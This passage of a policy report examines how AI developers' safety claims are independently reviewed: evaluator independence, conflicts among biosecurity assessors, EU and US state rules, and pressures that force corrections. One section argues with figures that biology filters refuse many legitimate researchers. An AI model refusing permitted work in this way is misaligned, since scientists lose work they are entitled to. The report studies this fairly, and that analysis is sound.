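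Money is probably not the main obstacle to outside review. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a review at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At $600,000 per review, four reviews a year for each of the dozen companies with safety frameworks would cost about $29 million. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) is more sceptical that outside assessment will help. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York's hiring law as an example of a scope too narrow to change employers' behaviour. A clearinghouse that assigns auditors at random would not solve this problem by itself, since an auditor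 can still be asked the wrong question.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic, which had a veto over METR's earlier reviews, cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions this time. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

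A week after the announcement, Evelyn Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The blogger SE Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it would not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges thought the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

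METR found significant problems in Anthropic's February risk report and published them while Anthropic still had a veto. But METR can criticise Anthropic only as long as Anthropic gives it access, and a reviewer in that position has a reason to save its objections for the worst problems.

### The case for letting developers choose

Developers argue that few people are qualified to do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies evaluate the safety of advanced AI full-time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company's own teams know its systems best, so outside assessment should supplement their work, not replace it. An auditor who doesn't understand how a model can hide its abilities might approve a dangerous one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the company's requirements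 for evaluators.

An evaluator that works with several developers would be an attractive target for attackers, and a developer has good reason to refuse one with poor security. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public AI models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

These are good reasons to limit who can be a reviewer, but not to let the developer make the final choice. An outside body could keep a list of reviewers who had passed tests of competence and security, and choose one from it for each review. The developer could reject one or two without giving a reason, much as American lawyers can reject a few potential jurors. It would then have to explain any further rejections, for example by showing that the reviewer also worked for a competitor.

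Nobody has yet set up such a list for AI. California legislators have considered a bill, AB 1405, that would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would create a public register and a way to report misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Business groups opposed it, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no professional standards.

A companion bill, SB 813, would create a commission to write such standards. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed that bill too unless legislators amended it, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough about every use of AI. Both objections have some merit, but if they prevail, companies will keep choosing reviewers who are not accountable to any professional body.

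### The same few biologists

Choosing reviewers is hardest in biology, where one organisation may have worked for everyone involved. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that assessed gain-of-function research for the US government, tested Claude's biological knowledge for Anthropic in 2023. Rocco Casagrande, who had led the government study, briefed White House officials that year on the danger from chatbots. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024 and later helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks. SecureBio also helped write those tasks. It now evaluates Anthropic and is a founding member of the forum that sets standards for evaluators.

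This can cause trouble even when everyone behaves well. People who wrote a test are poorly placed to notice what it leaves out, and people who have warned a government about a danger may find it awkward to report later that the danger was small. If one organisation holds all these roles, its mistakes can affect the test, the policy and the review without anyone else checking them.

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave almost nobody who understands the subject. The National Academies face the same problem, and US law lets them appoint an expert with an unavoidable conflict if they disclose it publicly. AI companies could disclose such conflicts too. They could also have the people who wrote a test explain it to the reviewers, but leave others to judge whether the results support the company's conclusion.

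Many of those judgements don't need a virologist. Any competent survey researcher could have noticed the flaw METR found in the answer options of Anthropic's employee survey. Statisticians can check how often graders agreed, and specialists in clinical trials can check whether a study had enough participants. Companies could save the biologists for questions only they can answer, such as whether a mistake in a plan would stop an attacker. They could also recruit biologists who have never worked on AI, who would need more training but have fewer ties to it.

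### People who bear the risk, and researchers whose work is blocked

Even an independent expert does not represent the public. A report discussed by Duo, a security company, argued that the communities most likely to be harmed by AI should have a larger role in auditing it. Government evaluators don't necessarily fill the gap. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on national security rather than the full range of public concerns.

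Some bodies reserve seats for particular groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a commission with one member for civil society, one for workers and two from businesses that develop or use AI. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, shows how hard it is to balance a board's membership. One of its founding members wrote in Just Security that Meta had picked many of the first members. The board now chooses its own members, but the writer thought it still had too many lawyers and too few ordinary users and people from outside Europe and North America.

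Public members could help without reading anything dangerous. They could help choose the reviewers, decide which harms a review must cover, and check that the published report covers them. Experts would still have to check the details. In Boston, for example, the community's choice of diseases left out the ones most likely to spread.

Scientists have a different complaint, which is that AI models refuse their legitimate questions. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a model about virology wants to cause harm, and that a filter stops 90% of those people and 1% of everyone else. It would block about 111 legitimate users for every attacker it stopped. That could be justified if the attacker might start a pandemic, but a reviewer who counts only the attacks that get through will never see the legitimate users who were blocked. None of the seven seats on California's proposed commission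 is for scientists who use AI in their work.

Reviewers could ask biologists to send them requests that a model had refused, and ask a university's biosafety office to confirm that the work was legitimate. The biologists would provide evidence of how the filter hinders legitimate work, but would not decide how strict it should be, since they benefit from a looser one. SecureBio already includes harmless questions when it tests safeguards, but refused requests from working virologists would be a harder test because many of those requests look much more like an attacker's.

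## What obliges companies and governments to respond

A company can hire an independent reviewer, receive a well-founded criticism and change nothing. It is more likely to act if it would otherwise lose money, permission to operate or its reputation. The European Union and three American states now put legal duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Most of these duties are to publish or report information, and very few cover how a company must respond to criticism. Governments also assess AI, and they are often just as free to ignore advice.

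### What the laws require of AI developers

| Rules | In force? | Disclosure | Outside review | Duty to respond to reviewers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | A full report on each model to the AI Office, and some summaries to the public | Required, with two exceptions | Must tell the AI Office whether and how evaluators' findings affected the decision to proceed | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
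| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used it | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as California | Optional | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as California | A yearly independent audit | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

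Illinois closely followed the definitions and structure of the other two state laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three laws mainly target companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework, its own policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If it doesn't follow that policy, it breaks the law and the state's attorney general can sue.

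Signing the European code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information, getting access to a model and recalling it.

The penalties differ greatly. A developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois, which is less than an hour's revenue.

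The rules also differ on which biological harms count. Under Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a biological risk is catastrophic only if a model could give expert-level help with making or releasing a weapon, and this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The European code covers biological attacks "or accidents," so companies that sign it have a reason to consult biosafety specialists, whose main concerns fall outside both the Illinois law and Anthropic's two thresholds.

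### Outside evaluators under the European code

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires a company to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to its own staff. The outsiders must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The full text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows two exceptions.

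A company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on the relevant tests and must not create a materially different route to harm. The exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but would rarely cover a new flagship that outperforms its predecessor.

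A company can also go ahead without outsiders if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In biology this exception could become routine, because so few organisations can test a model's knowledge of virology that all of them may be busy with other developers.

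Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, and that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The code does give some examples, including a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had eight days with the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5.

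The code is much stricter about what companies must tell the AI Office. Reed and colleagues graded company reports in 2025 and found that no company had stated a concrete result that would overturn its conclusion. Signatories must now describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for a model's safety would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. They must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any available reports by outside evaluators. They can't redact the version they give the AI Office unless national security law requires it.

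The public gets far less, because a company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore depend on the AI Office to notice a weak argument or a poor answer to an evaluator. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the office's staff but said there were too few of them. They supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

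### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. New York's legislators had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

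The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. These rules would not have prevented the rise in S&P's bond ratings after it began charging issuers, because a rating agency can want a client's future business without owning any of its shares.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may forbid copying or taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any important departures, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Regulators also get the redacted copy,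 so they may know less than the European AI Office does.

An audit like this might have caught the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because a review of internal controls includes checking whether safeguards run where the company thinks they do. It would help much less with the dispute over whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, because the auditor judges whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the framework's thresholds are sensible. The company can also change a threshold, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California already has the same rule, and in either state a company can make the change even if nobody finds its justification convincing.

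A company also does not have to accept the auditor's recommendations or reply to them, but it risks a larger fine if the next audit finds the same violation. Skipping the audit would be a poor way to save money, since the first fine could reach $1 million, well above Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a basic review.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law yet requires any of this. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

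By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compared that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
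- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others without the developer intending it. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Schiff's bill would put the most pressure on companies to respond to criticism before releasing a model, because they would have to satisfy the regulator first. Under the state laws, a company can release a model and argue about compliance afterwards.

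### Whether safety frameworks bind the companies that write them

A state can punish a company for breaking its framework only if the framework contains promises specific enough to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) tested 12 companies' frameworks for such promises, scoring each against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

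They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as oversight and audit | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best practices of all the others would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already made each of these commitments, which is evidence against the argument that stronger commitments are impractical. The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow those practices from older industries, while nobody has yet worked out how to measure some AI risks.

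Vague wording often weakened the commitments. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many described their limits with words like "severe" that an outsider can't measure. Several judged their risks partly by comparison with competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

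SaferAI's researchers scored the companies' promises against their own demanding standard, which they based on industries with decades of experience. The percentages don't measure how dangerous the companies are, how well the promises would work, or whether the companies were keeping them. Anthropic scored highest, but when the study came out in December 2025, the biological classifiers on its contractor platforms had been off for about seven months.

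California's law took effect the following month. It gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. A company could be fined for continuing to train a model if it had written "we will stop training if the model passes this test", but not if it had written "we may consider stopping". Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

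In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, which meant that outsiders could not tell from the text whether the company had broken its promise.

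### Boards and trusts

A reviewer whom managers ignore may be able to appeal to a higher authority. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious or unresolved problems to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of OpenAI's board.

Anthropic's trust can order an outside review of a risk report at any time, and OpenAI's committee can stop a release. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI preserve the committee's power as a condition of its restructuring, so the company can't quietly abolish it. Neither body appears to have publicly used its power. The trust did not order a review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, even though the company had just admitted that its February rating was too low.

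Board members may have raised objections in private and got what they wanted. But outsiders can't count on a power they have never seen anyone use, and most companies don't have an equivalent. Seven of the 12 companies in Stelling's study scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in any detail. The European code may improve this. Companies can meet one of its requirements by giving a board committee or another independent body responsibility for overseeing risk, and by keeping the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development.

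### Rules for the government's advisers

Governments also make mistakes when they assess risks, as the reviews in Kansas and Boston showed. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups of outsiders that advise US federal agencies, including the biosecurity board that read the bird flu papers in 2011.

An agency must give such a committee a written charter and choose members whose views are "fairly balanced." It must protect the committee's advice from improper influence by interest groups or the officials who appointed the members. It must also announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and send comments, and keep minutes that anyone can read. Because of these rules, outsiders can still trace what critics told the biosecurity board about gain-of-function research. The agency keeps some control, though, because a federal official approves the agenda, attends every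 meeting and can end it.

The exceptions matter most for subjects like AI and biology.

- Agencies can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets.
- A working group can meet in private if it reports to the full committee. The biosecurity board's working group drafted its gain-of-function advice this way.
- The Act doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, or outsiders who give their own opinions without trying to agree on joint advice.
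- The Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are exempt.
- National Academies panels have lighter rules, which let them deliberate in private.

An agency that wanted private advice about a company's model could therefore consult ten biologists one at a time. It would avoid the public meetings, but the biologists would have no chance to correct one another.

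Agencies don't have to follow a committee's advice or, in most cases, reply to it. But when a committee that advises the president submits a public report, the Act requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress within a year what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing. In November 2026, the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. If the report is public, Congress should get an answer, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to give one.

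Courts have sometimes protected advisers. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, arguing that the money created a conflict of interest. Critics replied that the rule removed many leading experts while letting people with industry funding stay. Two federal courts ruled against the agency in 2020 and it gave up the policy, but by then the affected scientists had been off the committees for more than two years.

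### How advisers and assessors lose their independence

Officials can upset a committee's balance because the Act does not stop them from replacing its members. In July 2014 the National Institutes of Health dismissed 11 of the biosecurity board's 23 members. The institutes described this as normal turnover that would bring in new expertise, and the dismissed members had served for an unusually long time. But the dismissals came while accidents at federal laboratories were in the news, and the board lost much of its experience three months before the government asked it to review gain-of-function research. Nobody can show that the old members would have given different advice.

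Administrations of both parties have dismissed entire groups of science advisers. President Biden's EPA dismissed every member of two scientific committees in 2021, saying it needed to undo political interference by the previous administration, and President Trump's EPA dismissed all the members of the same two committees in 2025. In April 2026 the Trump administration removed the entire National Science Board, which sets policy for the National Science Foundation and advises the president and Congress. Congress had given the board's members staggered six-year terms so that no president would normally replace them all at once, but it had not limited the president's power to remove them.

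Dismissals affect the advisers who remain or arrive later, even if the official reasons are sound. Advisers who have seen a whole board dismissed have a reason to soften unwelcome findings.

The government's own AI testers have a similar problem. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce Department official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to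 help manage the centre.

The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

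Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and METR raised commitments for seven times the centre's annual budget in six months. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said in a general statement that the president would ensure continued American leadership in the technology.

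No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a test result, but this is hard for outsiders to check because the centre no longer publishes its results. When it did, a biologist could compare them with a company's own. Now the public may learn about the centre's tests only when a developer chooses to describe them, as OpenAI did in its system card for GPT-5.5.

### The 2026 policy on high-risk biology

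The US government's newest review body for dangerous biology has some of the same weaknesses. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." The ban covers experiments that could, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be severe. Lynn Klotz asked for a ban on some of this work in 2015, but the biosecurity board rejected it.

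Research that might fall under the ban must go to a new independent review body, which makes sure that it doesn't. Funding agencies had 90 days to set up this body. Its members will be officials and experts in fields including microbiology, biosafety, biosecurity, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The body must provide their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy doesn't require the names to be public or reserve a seat for people who live near laboratories. Universities must also create their own review groups, and the policy only encourages them to include local residents.

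The central body should normally finish a review within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. It must publish a report on its recommendations every year, but it can leave out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory security, confidential business information, personal details or intellectual property. Those exceptions are broad enough for it to withhold the reasons for a controversial decision. The funding agency makes the final decision, and the policy does not require it to explain publicly why if it rejects the body's advice.

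Calling the body "independent" is also generous, because funding agencies create it and its members include government officials. The president's office has the final say over how agencies carry out the policy. If the body includes outside experts, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would normally apply, along with its rules on balanced membership and open meetings. But the policy doesn't mention the Act, and even if the Act applied, the body could close its discussions of confidential proposals.

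Scientists are the first to judge their own work, much as AI developers are the first to judge their own models. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might fall under the policy, and their institutions must certify the statement. Funding agencies check these statements, and the review body may audit up to 25% of those that answered "no". A false "no" that got past the agency would therefore have at least a 75% chance of escaping a random audit that year.

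A researcher or institution caught violating the policy could immediately lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more life sciences funding for up to five years. For a large university, this is a much more serious threat than a $1 million fine is for an AI company. It has little effect on a private laboratory that takes no federal money, and the government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop such laboratories. The policy also generally allows research done purely on computers, including the use of AI to design biological agents, although a group of federal agencies will monitor this work.

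### Which pressures forced a correction

Earlier cases give some idea of how well each kind of pressure works.

| Pressure | Case | What it forced |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Two small corrections, but no new survey |
| Court ruling | The Boston laboratory | A much better assessment before the most dangerous work could start |
| Withheld money | The Kansas laboratory | Two outside reviews and a second assessment, which was still inadequate |
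| Licence | The Kansas laboratory's federal registration | No work on foot-and-mouth disease until inspectors are satisfied |
| Fines | New York City's law on hiring software | Few published audits |

Publicity is the quickest of these and takes the least effort. It works well for an error that the company can fix quickly and would be embarrassed to defend. It did not make Anthropic release the logs that Representative Casar wanted, because the company evidently preferred being criticized to disclosing them.

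The Boston rulings achieved more than the hold on the Kansas money because they required a sound assessment, while the hold required only that one be submitted. Anyone who withholds money or permission to force a correction should therefore release it only if the new assessment is sound. Court action took years in Boston, however, and usually requires someone with the right to sue. Illinois's AI law gives outsiders no such right, so a biologist who spots a violation can only report it to the attorney general, who may not act.

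Regulators can only fine companies for violations that someone notices. In 2025, New York's state comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its hiring law. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The officials could impose penalties but apparently lacked the expertise to recognize violations. State attorneys general could have the same trouble with AI frameworks, which are far more technical. Illinois's auditors may help by pointing out violations, if the redactions don't hide them.

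A licence requires the applicant to produce convincing evidence before doing anything dangerous. This makes it the strongest of the five, but also the one that does the most harm if the regulator is slow or wrongly refuses. A drug company could lose months of useful work while officials examined a harmless model. The Commission's power is a compromise, because companies can release a model first but the Commission can later restrict or recall it.

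Licensing would also give a lot of power to the agency that ran it. All three proposals in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its results. Before giving the regulator the power to approve models, Congress would need to protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal without good cause, as far as the courts allow, and require the agency to publish the reasons for its decisions.
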